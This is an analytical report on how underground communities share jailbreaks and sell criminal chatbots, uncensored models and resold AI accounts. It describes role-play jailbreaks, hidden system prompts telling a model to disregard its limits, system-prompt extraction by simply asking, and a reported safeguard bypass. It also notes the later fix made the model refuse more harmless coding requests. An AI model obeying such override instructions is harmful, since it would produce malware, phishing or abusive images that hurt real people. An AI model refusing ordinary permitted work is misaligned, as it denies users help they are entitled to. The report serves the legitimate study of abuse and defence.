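# How underground communities trade jailbreaks and AI models with safeguards removed

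## What is traded and where

Since shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have shared and sold ways of getting harmful output from AI models. Buyers want things that mainstream chatbots decline to produce, such as malware, phishing emails (messages that trick the reader into handing over passwords or money) and sexual images of real people. Some suppliers are career criminals, but many others are hobbyists who give their work away.

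### Why models refuse, and who can correct them

A developer first trains a language model on a vast amount of writing to predict the next word. This training sets the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. At this stage the model will continue harmful text, such as a ransom note, as readily as harmless text. It learns to refuse in a second round of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare its answers and the developer adjusts the weights to make the preferred answers more likely. When the request is for ransomware, the preferred answer is a refusal. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes separate filters that companies add to check what goes into and comes out of the model and block forbidden categories of content. Companies can also decide who may open an account and whom to ban. The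 term "safeguards" covers the refusal training, the filters and the account rules.

A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model answer a request its safeguards should refuse. Jailbreaks are possible because training gives a model only a strong tendency to refuse, and an unusual framing of the same request can fall outside the patterns the training covered.

Most people reach these models through a provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that runs a model and offers it to users. Every request and answer passes through the provider's servers. This makes abuse monitoring possible, which is the work of detecting, investigating and stopping harmful use. It also means that a correction on the server reaches every user at once. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how Google staff disable malicious accounts and use what they learn to improve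 both the filters and the model. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes much the same practice at Anthropic, which also shares intelligence about attackers with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, publishes the trained parameters, and anyone can download, run and alter them. Once a copy is on somebody else's computer, the developer can neither read the conversations nor push a fix. The owner of the copy can also alter it until it no longer refuses harmful requests. The result is called an uncensored model.

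Simonovich (2025), in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral*, examined two chatbots that sellers had advertised on the same hacking forum. One ran on Grok, which xAI hosts itself, and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reported that xAI could in theory spot the seller's hidden instructions and cut off access, though Simonovich warned of a cat-and-mouse game. If a seller hosts a private copy of Mixtral, no one can cut off access in this way.

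*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), which analysed discussions from cybercrime forums up to mid-2026, reports that the downloadable models in use there were slower and generally far less useful than commercial ones, and needed a lot of hardware. A downloaded copy also stays the same, which appeals to jailbreakers because a jailbreak that works on it will keep working. After late 2024, forum users mostly described jailbreaks for mainstream chatbots that lasted a week or a few days.

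### Four goods and the work around them

Jailbreak prompts are the simplest thing on offer. They are text that anyone can write, and most circulate free, but sellers can charge for replacing a prompt each time the model's provider blocks it.

A criminal chatbot, often nicknamed "dark AI", is a chat service that its seller advertises for crime, whatever model it runs on. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how these services come to market. The maker puts a web page or chat window in front of a commercial or uncensored model, then advertises paid access on forums and markets. A service that runs on another company's model is called a wrapper. It passes users' requests to that model, usually after adding hidden instructions, which in this trade are typically a jailbreak. Sellers tend not to disclose this. Google reported in February 2026 that the criminal chatbot Xanthorox relied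 on jailbroken commercial models, although its seller advertised an independent one.

One reason criminals pay for jailbreaks that circulate free, according to Trend Micro's *Surging Hype*, is that they fear being tracked if they use ChatGPT directly. A wrapper acts as an intermediary between them and ChatGPT.

People mostly share uncensored models for free. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) finds little overlap between the people who remove the refusals and those who repackage the results into compressed files that run on a home computer. One exception to the free sharing is a commercial AI company that commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known hobbyist maker and charges customers to use it.

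Access resale is the sale of stolen, fraudulently opened or shared accounts and keys for commercial models. A key is a password-like code that lets a program use a model. Much of the demand is mundane. Hughes and colleagues found forum users who kept hitting usage limits and wanted cheap premium accounts, and others who wanted help getting round a ban. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes more organised groups that open trial accounts in bulk and pool many accounts behind one relay, which lowers costs and makes it harder to tell who sent each request.

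People also trade tutorials and custom work related to all four. Forum members trade "methods", which are usually instructions for using AI-generated text and images in a fraud or a low-paying online scheme. By 2026, Hughes and colleagues saw members requesting and advertising AI skills and small jobs, such as removing the watermarks that mainstream models add to images. At the expensive end, Simonovich mentions private installations of a criminal chatbot and signs that criminals were recruiting AI experts to build custom models.

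| What is on offer | Who makes it | Who pays | What the provider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts | Hobbyists, researchers, forum members | Usually nobody; some buyers pay for a prompt that the seller keeps working | The whole conversation, under the user's own account |
| Criminal chatbots | Small sellers, most of them wrapping another company's model | Subscribers | With a wrapper, the requests and hidden instructions, but under the seller's account; with a downloaded model, nothing |
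| Uncensored models | Mostly hobbyists, with others repackaging their work | Usually nobody; a few companies commission models or charge for hosted use | Nothing once the copy runs on someone else's machine |
| Access resale | Account thieves, people who open accounts in bulk, subscribers who share | Users who want cheap or anonymous access, or who have lost their own account | The requests, but attached to the wrong person or mixed with other people's |
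| Tutorials and custom work | Forum members, freelancers | Beginners, and sellers who need something built | Nothing until somebody tries the result on a hosted model |

The categories in the table overlap. A single criminal chatbot can consist of a free jailbreak, a thin wrapper and a stolen API key, sold together for a monthly fee.

### The venues

Much of this activity is legal. Posting a jailbreak usually violates a provider's terms of use but no criminal law, and people alter open-weight models to write fiction, to test their own networks or out of curiosity. Selling stolen accounts is illegal, as is using any of these goods to defraud someone. Hobbyists, researchers and criminals use some of the same places, and an outsider often cannot tell them apart.

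The most visible trading places are public social platforms, especially Reddit, and websites where users post and rate all kinds of prompts. Shen and colleagues note that one Reddit community for jailbreaking ChatGPT drew 12,800 members in six months. Anyone can read its posts, including the providers' staff.

Anyone can register on open hacking forums, and many members are beginners. Members discuss malware and stolen accounts, as well as video-game cheats, search-engine spam and ways to make a few hundred dollars a week. Hughes and colleagues read the threads about dark AI and found mostly requests for free access and speculation about the future of hacking, with very little about what anyone had done with the tools.

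Vetted forums screen applicants, and their members tend to be more experienced. AI products do reach these forums. Krebs on Security (2023) found the maker of WormGPT, the best-known criminal chatbot, promoting it on what Krebs considered a far more serious forum than the one where it first went on sale. Public evidence about vetted forums is otherwise thin. The forum data used by Hughes and colleagues exclude invitation-only groups and people who deal only in private, so the best-studied venues are probably the least professional ones.

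Dark-web markets are shopping sites reachable only through anonymity software such as Tor. Many offer escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the buyer accepts the goods. AI seems to be a small part of what these markets sell. Lin and colleagues searched five of them in 2023 and found criminal chatbots for sale on two.

Messaging channels, mainly on Telegram and Discord, let a seller advertise, answer complaints and deliver the product in the same app. One of the chatbots that Simonovich tested ran entirely as a Telegram bot, and its channel had about 7,500 members. Discord groups need an invitation link, but Shen and colleagues found the ones they studied through a public directory, so they were easy to join.

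Model-hosting and code-hosting sites, chiefly Hugging Face and GitHub, are ordinary infrastructure for the software industry, and uncensored models are a tiny part of what they carry. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied about two million models on Hugging Face. In searches up to March 2026, 10a Labs found some 12,000 repositories there connected with removing safeguards, well under one percent of that number. On GitHub, 10a Labs classed a quarter of the applications built around uncensored models as explicitly malicious, while the rest could serve either honest or harmful purposes. The people who repackage models are similarly hard to classify. One of the three busiest has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds and seems to have included uncensored ones only incidentally.

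### From shared prompts to resold accounts

The earliest jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection date from December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. People posted them on Reddit and Discord and improved on one another's work, and at first there was little to buy.

By Simonovich's account, the maker of WormGPT began work on it in February 2023, announced it on an open hacking forum in March and started selling it there in June, promising an alternative to ChatGPT for "all sorts of illegal stuff". It ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model that the research group EleutherAI had released in 2021 and that nobody had trained to refuse requests. In July the security firm SlashNext used WormGPT to write a phishing email aimed at company employees and called the results unsettling, and the press covered it.

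The maker, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, told Krebs on Security that roughly 200 customers had paid and that only about a third of the work was his own. Retreating from his earlier advertising, he said he had blocked subjects ranging from murder to ransomware and wanted people to see the service as uncensored rather than criminal. On the forums, he was still assuring customers that it would write malware that antivirus programs would miss. Krebs published his identity on 8 August 2023, and the service closed the same day. Its makers blamed the publicity.

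Hughes and colleagues reproduce a message in which people who said they had built a widely reported criminal chatbot complained about media coverage. The product is not named, but the details, including the use of GPT-J, fit WormGPT. The self-described builders conceded that anyone could get the same results or better from ChatGPT with a well-known jailbreak. If the message is genuine, the trade's most famous product offered very little that buyers could not have got for free.

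Imitators of WormGPT were already on sale when it closed. Lin and colleagues date FraudGPT and WolfGPT to July 2023, and DarkBERT, Evil-GPT and several more to August. Two smaller products based on jailbreaks date to April, before WormGPT went on sale. Several of the imitators appeared before the closure, so their arrival was not displacement, which is the movement of a trade to another place, product or method after a disruption.

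During 2024 the trade turned to mainstream models. SecurityWeek's *Criminal Use of AI Growing, But Lags Behind Defenders* (2024) reported in May that Trend Micro, a security company, had found only one real criminal model, WormGPT, alongside a growing number of jailbreaking services. On the forums, talk of jailbreaking the big commercial chatbots largely replaced talk of dark AI from early 2024. After the original WormGPT was gone, new sellers gave its name to the Mixtral chatbot in October 2024 and to the Grok chatbot in February 2025. By the end of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho wrote in *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* that the market had settled around a few lasting sellers, nearly all of them offering jailbroken commercial models. They found no model that criminals had built themselves and ran on their own machines.

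Access resale is the part of the trade that grew in 2026, although forum threads about reselling OpenAI credit had appeared within months of ChatGPT's release. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described pooled and bulk-opened accounts as an industrial-scale practice, with state-linked hackers among the users. It gave no figure for the growth, but forum activity supports the claim indirectly. From January 2026, large numbers of forum members began using Claude for everyday coding, and offers of cheap Claude access followed, many of them fake. By the middle of the year, enough "rippers" (forum slang for traders who cheat other criminals) were selling nonexistent Claude accounts that other members remarked on it.

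## How jailbreak prompts spread through open communities

Most jailbreak prompts are free, unlike stolen and resold accounts. People post them in public, so researchers can follow a prompt from its first appearance until it stops working. The most detailed record comes from Shen and colleagues, who gathered a year's worth of prompts in 2023. The models they tested are obsolete, so their success rates no longer apply, but prompts still spread from their writers to other users in a recognisably similar way.

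### The 2023 collection

The researchers collected 15,140 prompts from three Reddit groups, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They counted 1,405 of these, a little over 9%, as jailbreaks, relying mainly on the posters' own labels, such as a tag on a Reddit post or the word "jailbreak" in a title. As a check, three people classified a sample of 400 by hand. They agreed with one another almost perfectly, but that does not show how often the posters' labels were right.

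Many of the 1,405 jailbreak prompts were near-copies of one another. To find out which, Shen and colleagues compared every pair, nearly a million in all, by Levenshtein distance. This is the number of single characters one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. They converted the distances into similarity scores and linked any two prompts that scored above 0.5. A standard algorithm, the Louvain method, then divided the resulting network into 131 clusters, with many links within each cluster and few between them.

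The paper's 131 "communities", a term from network science, are clusters of similarly worded prompts, not groups of people. One community may contain prompts from dozens of strangers, and one person's prompts may fall into several communities. The total isn't a count of techniques either, because the method compares spelling rather than meaning and can put two prompts that use the same trick in different words into different clusters.

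About nine in ten clusters held fewer than nine prompts. The researchers studied the eleven largest in detail.

### Writing, testing and copying

Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak prompt, 632 did so only once. Another 28 accounts shared prompts over more than 100 days, posting nine each on average, or about 250 in total. The most active, on Discord, refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days and quickly carried them over from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. The number of people who post regularly may be even smaller, since someone active on both Reddit and Discord would count as two accounts.

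Once someone posts a prompt, other people try it. Shen and colleagues found that commenters often discussed whether a prompt worked, and that people wrote variants of the successful ones. The oldest large cluster of similar prompts grew from a role-play prompt that asked ChatGPT to act as a character with no rules. Prompts in a later cluster added several more tricks and were more than twice as long. Jailbreaks overall grew longer over the year, and the longest appeared in the months when OpenAI updated ChatGPT, presumably because people were fixing prompts that had just failed.

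It is not clear that the extra text helped. The correlation between a prompt's length and its success was weak (0.156) and not statistically significant. Some of what people copied from one version to the next may have been superstition. That would fit the way practitioners talked about the work in *Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025), which draws on interviews with 28 people who attack language models. One rejected the idea of a toolbox and preferred "pile of powders and potions", with no way of knowing what was in them.

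A typical small cluster of prompts involved two accounts and two sources and lasted 42 days. The large clusters averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people keep sharing prompts that work and drop those that don't, but their tests support this only weakly. They put 390 questions that OpenAI's rules disallowed to GPT-3.5, several times each, and counted how often it gave a real answer. It answered 68.5% of the time with prompts from the large clusters and 64.4% with a random sample from the small ones. Many obscure prompts were therefore about as effective as the famous ones, and chance or a well-placed first post may have strongly influenced which became famous.

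Jailbreak prompts then spread to websites that collect them. In April 2023, Fortune (2023) described one where visitors could add their own jailbreaks, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. Its owner also ran a newsletter and said it had several thousand followers. Visitors to such a site can find a working prompt without reading through the arguments on Reddit. On average, a cluster of prompts reached the websites 23 days after it first appeared on Reddit or Discord. Some took far longer, in at least one case because the posters on Discord had asked others not to spread their prompts.

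Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord accounted for most of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues found each month. From September, websites contributed more than 75%, which the researchers read as a change in users' habits. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because one of the three websites in the collection has no prompts later than May 2023 and another has none later than June, so the whole increase comes from the third. Hobbyists on that site began to package a jailbreak with a model, more or less as a wrapper, so that visitors could simply start typing. Reddit and Discord became places to advertise these packages.

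### How a prompt stops working

Inie and colleagues note that a few enthusiasts' public collections of jailbreaks quickly became a resource for model developers, because the developers urgently needed people to find weaknesses in their models. Researchers also report what they find. Shen and colleagues sent their findings to OpenAI and four other organisations, but only one had acknowledged them by the time they submitted their paper.

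The researchers tested 55 of the prompts, five from each of the eleven large clusters, on three successive versions of GPT-3.5 to see what providers did about them.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Disallowed questions answered without a jailbreak | With a jailbreak, average of 55 | With the best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

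The first column is high because the disallowed topics included legal opinions and political lobbying, which the model would usually help with anyway. Without a jailbreak, it answered only about 5% of questions about illegal activity.

The June update changed almost nothing, but by November users who asked a question directly got an answer four times as often as those who first pasted in a well-known jailbreak. The model even refused to add one and one when the sum came with one of the old prompts. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an unannounced safeguard against the jailbreaks themselves. If so, these prompts stopped working because they had become popular.

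The safeguard had limits. Rewording the best prompts raised the top success rate from 48% to as much as 86%. Of 129 prompts from the smaller clusters, three still worked more than 80% of the time, including two from Discord.

The longest-lived cluster lasted 280 days, from 8 February to 15 November 2023, and the original role-play cluster lasted 276. These figures run from the first posting of any variant to the last, so they measure how long people kept sharing a family of prompts. A single prompt may have worked for less time. Still, the tests suggest a good prompt from early 2023 could have kept working until the autumn, whereas forum users after late 2024 spoke of prompts lasting a week or a few days.

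Inie and colleagues call prompts "fragile" and observe that particular techniques go out of date sooner than the broader strategies behind them. Jailbreaks written for one company's model can also work on another's. The best ChatGPT jailbreaks of 2023 succeeded more than 90% of the time on Google's PaLM 2 and on the Chinese model ChatGLM. In July 2026 the security firm Mindgard showed that a prompt that had led ChatGPT to produce sexual and violent images also worked on Grok, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). The prompt was simple and never explicitly asked for such images. After one provider fixes a flaw like this, the others still have to find it themselves.

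A provider under pressure can now act quickly. In June 2026 the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and that the model had then identified several software vulnerabilities. On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not quickly check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to recognise the reported behaviour. The classifier blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July.

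As a side effect, the model refused more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also maintains that the jailbreak exposed nothing dangerous, since several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Few jailbreaks will get this much attention, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that this one passed through an open community.

### Why people give prompts away

Inie and colleagues held their interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. They first approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each of them whom else to talk to. The 28 participants included professors, a penetration tester (someone paid to break into computer systems), an artist, staff of Microsoft and Google, and a person who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Some worked on professional red teams, which attack their own side's systems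 to find weaknesses before real attackers do, but most did their jailbreaking in their own time.

Curiosity and fun were the most common reasons for jailbreaking. One participant described starting with an idle question about what a model would do and getting "trapped for an hour or two". Others made a game of it, challenging friends and family to get a methamphetamine recipe or a tax evasion plan out of a chatbot. Many were also worried, and one wanted to use a public jailbreak to show people that OpenAI did not have its models under control.

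People who think like this have little reason to charge for their prompts. A prompt seldom took more than an afternoon to write, and it would be hard to sell twice because anyone who has seen it can copy it. The writers wanted other people to see their work. One participant estimated that the result of a joke request they had written reached 100,000 people on Twitter. Another hoped for a job offer. Even members of professional red teams went to Twitter for ideas when they started to build their own tools.

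The participants were careful to credit whoever came up with a prompt, and one who had written up a collection of jailbreaks worried that the interviewers would think they had invented them all. The group was small enough for this to work. One participant estimated that it had at most a dozen active people on Twitter, who traded variations in group chats as if doing improvised comedy. Only one participant had ever received a complaint about posting jailbreaks, and only once.

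Some people simply dislike the restrictions. A few of the participants doubted that rude or offensive output did much harm, despite the attention it got in the press. Anthropic concedes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that many users found Fable 5's safeguards too broad, and the company has explained that it deliberately set them to block some requests that were probably harmless. People who keep running into such refusals have a reason to look for a jailbreak even if they mean no harm. Nobody seems to have measured how many jailbreak users fit this description.

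The interviews reveal little about malicious use, because Inie and colleagues looked for people who shared openly and defined the activity partly by its lack of malice. They acknowledge that participants were unlikely to confess to crimes. All of the interviews took place before WormGPT went on sale. They are good evidence of why people wrote and posted jailbreaks in the first months, but they don't show what readers did with them.

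### Closed groups and paid alternatives

The main Reddit group for jailbreaking ChatGPT had more than 229,000 members when Reddit banned it without warning in December 2025, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported. Reddit cited a rule against interfering with the normal use of the site, though some users guessed that it was protecting its business deals with AI companies.

A more likely explanation comes from The Star (2025), which relays WIRED's account of what appears to be the same ban. Members had been swapping ways to make Google's Gemini alter the clothing in photographs. One posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked for her to be shown in a bikini, and another member did so. WIRED alerted Reddit, which removed the material. A spokesperson pointed to the site's rule against intimate images made without consent and said that Reddit had banned the group. Reddit therefore seems to have been reacting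 to the abuse of real people's pictures, and the ban is weak evidence that it now forbids all talk of jailbreaking.

New terms for X (formerly Twitter) took effect on 15 January 2026. PiunikaWeb reports that they prohibit jailbreaking and related methods of overriding safety controls, and that offenders can lose their accounts. X's *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) is vaguer, mentioning additional prohibitions on interfering with X's services and making users responsible for their prompts and the outputs. A rule about X's own services would plainly cover attacks on Grok, which is part of X, but it is less clear whether it would cover posting a jailbreak for ChatGPT.

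PiunikaWeb described the big platforms' actions as a coordinated effort but gave no evidence of coordination. Hours after the ban, it also reported that members of the banned group were already moving to Discord, but it gave no figures. If many of them did move, the prompts are now harder for outsiders to find and may spread more slowly.

Meanwhile, providers have begun to pay for some of the same skill through bounties, which are rewards for reporting a weakness privately. The large bounties are for "universal" jailbreaks, single methods that unlock a range of dangerous answers. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) compared seven AI companies in July 2025. Anthropic offered up to $25,000, Google's programme excluded jailbreaks, and DeepSeek had no programme for them. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak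 on biological risks from $25,000 to $50,000 and replaced its bounty for one model with a permanent private programme.

The bounties pay a lot of money for prompts that would otherwise earn upvotes, but their conditions conflict with nearly everything the hobbyists told Inie and colleagues they enjoyed. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic and OpenAI both require participants in their biology bounties to apply or be invited and to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic accepts only people who can show relevant experience. Winners cannot post their prompts for other people to build on.

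In HackAPrompt, a global competition that Inie and colleagues mention, entrants worked through ten levels of obstacles, usually to make a model print a set phrase. The contest gave its organisers a large collection of jailbreaks for research.

Bounties probably appeal to people like those behind the 28 persistent accounts of 2023, and hardly at all to the hundreds who posted once. Nobody has published a count of how many of those persistent users have stopped sharing jailbreaks to collect rewards instead.

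Anthropic has since built its preference for private reporting into a draft scale, published in July 2026, for the severity of jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Anthropic rates each jailbreak on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it. A jailbreak that is already public gets the highest score on the last of these, and one that a trusted reporter has kept confidential gets zero. The same prompt can therefore count as more severe because its author posted it, which is what the people in the interviews set out to do.

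Anthropic also opened a channel on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5. The channel doesn't cover prompts that get a chatbot to swear or write erotica, so people who write those still have reason to post them on Discord.

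## How criminal chatbots are built and sold

A seller can make money from a free jailbreak by putting it behind a login page and charging for access. In 2025 and 2026, sellers advertised a month's access to criminal chatbots for $8 to $300. According to Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here*, early sellers found that wrapping an existing model was cheap and that a slick name attracted buyers.

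ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026), a security company's survey of the market, describes most criminal chatbots as wrappers that apply a jailbreak to an existing model, access resold at a markup, or scams whose sellers take the money and disappear. It calls models that criminals built from scratch "vanishingly rare".

### Inside Kriminal

Kriminal, a chatbot on sale in 2026, is unusually easy to analyze because its makers left a list of their suppliers in the website's code. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* (August 2026) examines that code.

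The storefront is an ordinary website that anyone can find through Google, with a login button, a price list and a record of recent updates. When ThreatDown looked, the homepage listed more than 18,400 messages and 2,300 active users, or about eight messages per user. At the standard price of ten cents each, those messages would have cost about $1,840. The seller's income could be higher, because subscribers pay in advance for messages they may never send, but the figures are the seller's own, and the seller had no reason to understate them.

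Kriminal's customers pay in cryptocurrency through a processor that does not check their identity. Besides a limited free tier, it sells monthly subscriptions with about 200 messages for $12.99, 600 for $34.99, 1,200 for $59.99 or 1,800 for $99. The $99 subscription costs slightly more per message than the $59.99 one, but it adds four characters, described in the code as specialists in money flows, exploits, documents and false identities. Kriminal also charges separately for some jobs, such as 55 to 90 cents for a dossier on a person and 12 cents for tracing a cryptocurrency payment. Customers who write software can connect Kriminal to their usual coding tools.

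Kriminal is a wrapper around commercial models that the seller pays to use. A wrapper adds hidden instructions, which developers call a system prompt. Simonovich explained to The Record that the user's messages are added to a conversation that already contains the system prompt, so the model processes both together. Legitimate businesses use the same mechanism to make a model answer as their customer-service assistant. Kriminal's system prompt tells the model to play a character called Kriminal and to disregard anything that would limit its answers. ThreatDown's researchers obtained the full prompt by asking the chatbot for it.

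Kriminal's code shows that the chatbot relies on other companies' models, although its seller had described it on a cybercrime network as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API" (the connection through which one program uses another). The code lists xAI's Grok as the main engine for all chats, and next to each supplier's name is a link to the page where Kriminal's operators top up their credit. They rent Mistral Large and Meta's Llama 3.3 through a company that passes requests on to many models. They also offer Anthropic's Claude for long documents, at 15 cents a message, but the code does not show how they access it.

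When the researchers asked the chatbot to drop its character, it said it was Grok 4, but the code lists only versions of Grok 3. The code is better evidence because models are often wrong about their own version. Both indicate that the chatbot runs on an xAI model.

ThreatDown argues that this patchwork makes Kriminal resilient because each supplier sees only its own part. The web host sees traffic, and the payment processor sees a payment but not what it was for. Taking down the whole operation would require about a dozen separate complaints. The argument is weaker for xAI, whose servers receive the hidden instructions along with the questions. If xAI recognised those instructions and closed the seller's account, Kriminal would lose its main model, at least until the seller opened another account or switched to one of the other models.

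### Who can shut down the model

Providers can end a service that runs on their models, sometimes without meaning to. Three of the services that Lin and colleagues studied in 2023 (WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT) ran on two older OpenAI models that refused very few requests. At least two of the services worked without a jailbreak. All three stopped working when OpenAI retired both models on 4 January 2024.

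A seller can avoid this dependence by using an uncensored model. FreedomGPT, another service from 2023, used an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports evidence of uncensored models in hundreds of malicious applications. If the seller runs the model on a rented private machine, only the machine's owner or the police can shut it down, and the police have to find it first.

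Other sellers take an ordinary open-weight model, with its refusal training intact, and give it hidden instructions to act as if it had no restrictions. The WormGPT variant built on Mixtral worked this way. Such a model may still refuse some requests, because the instructions have to overcome its training every time. How hard it is to shut down depends more on where it runs than on which model it is. On a private machine, it is as hard to shut down as an uncensored model. But Kriminal's operators rent their open-weight models from other companies, which could cut them off.

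Some sellers offer software instead of a service. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) describes an advertisement for APEX AI, an attack-planning tool that each buyer would run independently. No provider could ban these buyers, and their copies would keep working if the seller disappeared. Trellix considers this independence the tool's most significant technical feature. However, a possibly related seller later offered a product of the same name through a website for $100 a month. If that product was the successor, the seller had returned to running a service that could be taken down.

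### The Malla study

The most thorough study of criminal chatbots is still the one by Lin and colleagues, who called them "Malla", short for malicious applications of large language models. Its data cover November 2022 to October 2023, and most of the models involved are long obsolete.

The researchers searched nine underground markets and forums for 145 terms related to language models and collected 13,353 listings. They filtered these with GPT-4 and checked the results by hand. Only 25 listings, about 0.2%, advertised a criminal chatbot. Eleven sellers posted them, offering 14 services in all, and one seller posted 11 of the 25. Most of the sellers' accounts were new and seemed to exist mainly to promote the chatbots.

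The study is better known for its total of 212 services and projects. The other 198 were free bots on Poe and FlowGPT, legitimate websites where anyone can combine a model with some instructions and publish the result. To find them, Lin and colleagues searched both sites for suspicious terms, ran a text classifier on the descriptions, and then sent each remaining bot a set of malicious requests three times. They counted a bot if it gave at least one usable answer, so they could have included a bot whose model simply failed to refuse once. The figure of 14 is therefore the better guide to the size of the commercial market.

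The free bots were popular, though. Those on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular bots of other kinds.

To identify the models, the researchers read source code and hosting pages and monitored network traffic. For three services, they also trained a classifier on about 15,000 answers from six candidate models to recognise each model's style. Its precision and recall were both 0.87, so it was usually right but made some errors. The researchers found eight models in total, six hosted by OpenAI or Anthropic and two downloadable. GPT-3.5 powered 174 of the 198 free bots.

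They also recovered 182 jailbreak prompts. Of these, 127 were visible on the bots' pages and three were in the source code of paid services. The researchers got the other 52 by inducing bots to repeat their hidden instructions, which worked on 93% of the bots where they could check the result. Many of the prompts resembled jailbreaks that were already circulating for free. The recovered part of the instructions behind EscapeGPT, which cost $64.98 a month, closely matched a prompt on a public jailbreak site.

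Most services charged by the month, from about $65 for EscapeGPT to $199 for BLACKHATGPT. A few sold access outright, such as Evil-GPT for $10 and WolfGPT for $150, and DarkGPT charged 78 cents for 50 messages. The researchers note that even the most expensive subscription cost half as much as a $399 worm, a conventional piece of malware sold on the same forums. That comparison makes the chatbots look like better value than they were, since the buyer of the worm got a finished program.

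Lin and colleagues obtained nine of the 14 services, paying for seven and getting free samples of the other two. They tested how often each one produced code that would at least compile, meaning that a computer could turn it into a program.

| Service | Price | Model | Malicious code that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 | 67% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | OpenAI Davinci-003 | 65% |
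| Evil-GPT | $10 once | OpenAI Davinci-003 | 57% |
| WolfGPT | $150 once | OpenAI Davinci-002 | 52% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Uncensored Llama 2 | 21% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% |

EscapeGPT, BadGPT and XXXGPT all ran on GPT-3.5, yet their success rates ranged from 67% to 5%. Much of the gap came from answers that contained no code. BadGPT seems to have added no jailbreak, so its customers paid $120 a month for a model OpenAI offered to everyone. The researchers found no clear relationship between price and quality.

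When the researchers asked all nine services for programs to exploit two specific, publicly known vulnerabilities, they got 50 programs, of which 22 compiled and none worked. Some only printed a description of the vulnerability. In a test with 83 people, participants recognised 78% of the chatbots' phishing emails as phishing, against 69% of phishing emails that predated GPT-3.5. The emails in the test had no sender addresses, which people normally rely on to spot phishing. Current models write far better code and prose than GPT-3.5 did, so these results from 2023 don't show what customers would get now.

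The study's estimate of WormGPT's revenue appears too high. Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments to two cryptocurrency addresses that WormGPT used between 20 July and 12 September 2023, and put the total at $28,325. But the coins they list, about 0.24 bitcoin and 2.41 ether, were worth only some $10,000 to $12,000 at that summer's prices. They valued the bitcoin at $26,783 and the ether at $1,542, which are very close to the prices of a single bitcoin and a single ether in October 2023, so they may have entered the price of one coin instead of the value of the payments. The lower total works out at about $130 a payment, which is also closer to WormGPT's advertised fee of €109 a month.

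The last of those payments arrived five weeks after WormGPT closed, and its storefront was still up in June 2024. The researchers paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT and received nothing. By March 2024, only four of the nine services they had obtained still worked, although 24 of the 25 original listings were still online. Counting advertisements therefore overestimates how many services exist.

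### Prices and tests since 2025

Sellers still use the old names, and Rapid7 (2026) treats WormGPT as the prime example of a criminal brand that lasts. In 2026, ThreatDown found a WormGPT billed as an "Ethical Hacking AI" for security professionals. In 2025, The Record reported typical prices of €60 to €100 a month or €550 a year for chatbots under this and similar names, with some sellers charging €5,000 for a private installation.

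Xanthorox costs more, at $300 a month, or $2,500 a year for a package that includes customisation and round-the-clock support. Its maker announced it in October 2024 and promised a model built from scratch and run on private servers that did not depend on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The maker kept a public documentation page and a video channel, and said the product was for ethical hacking.

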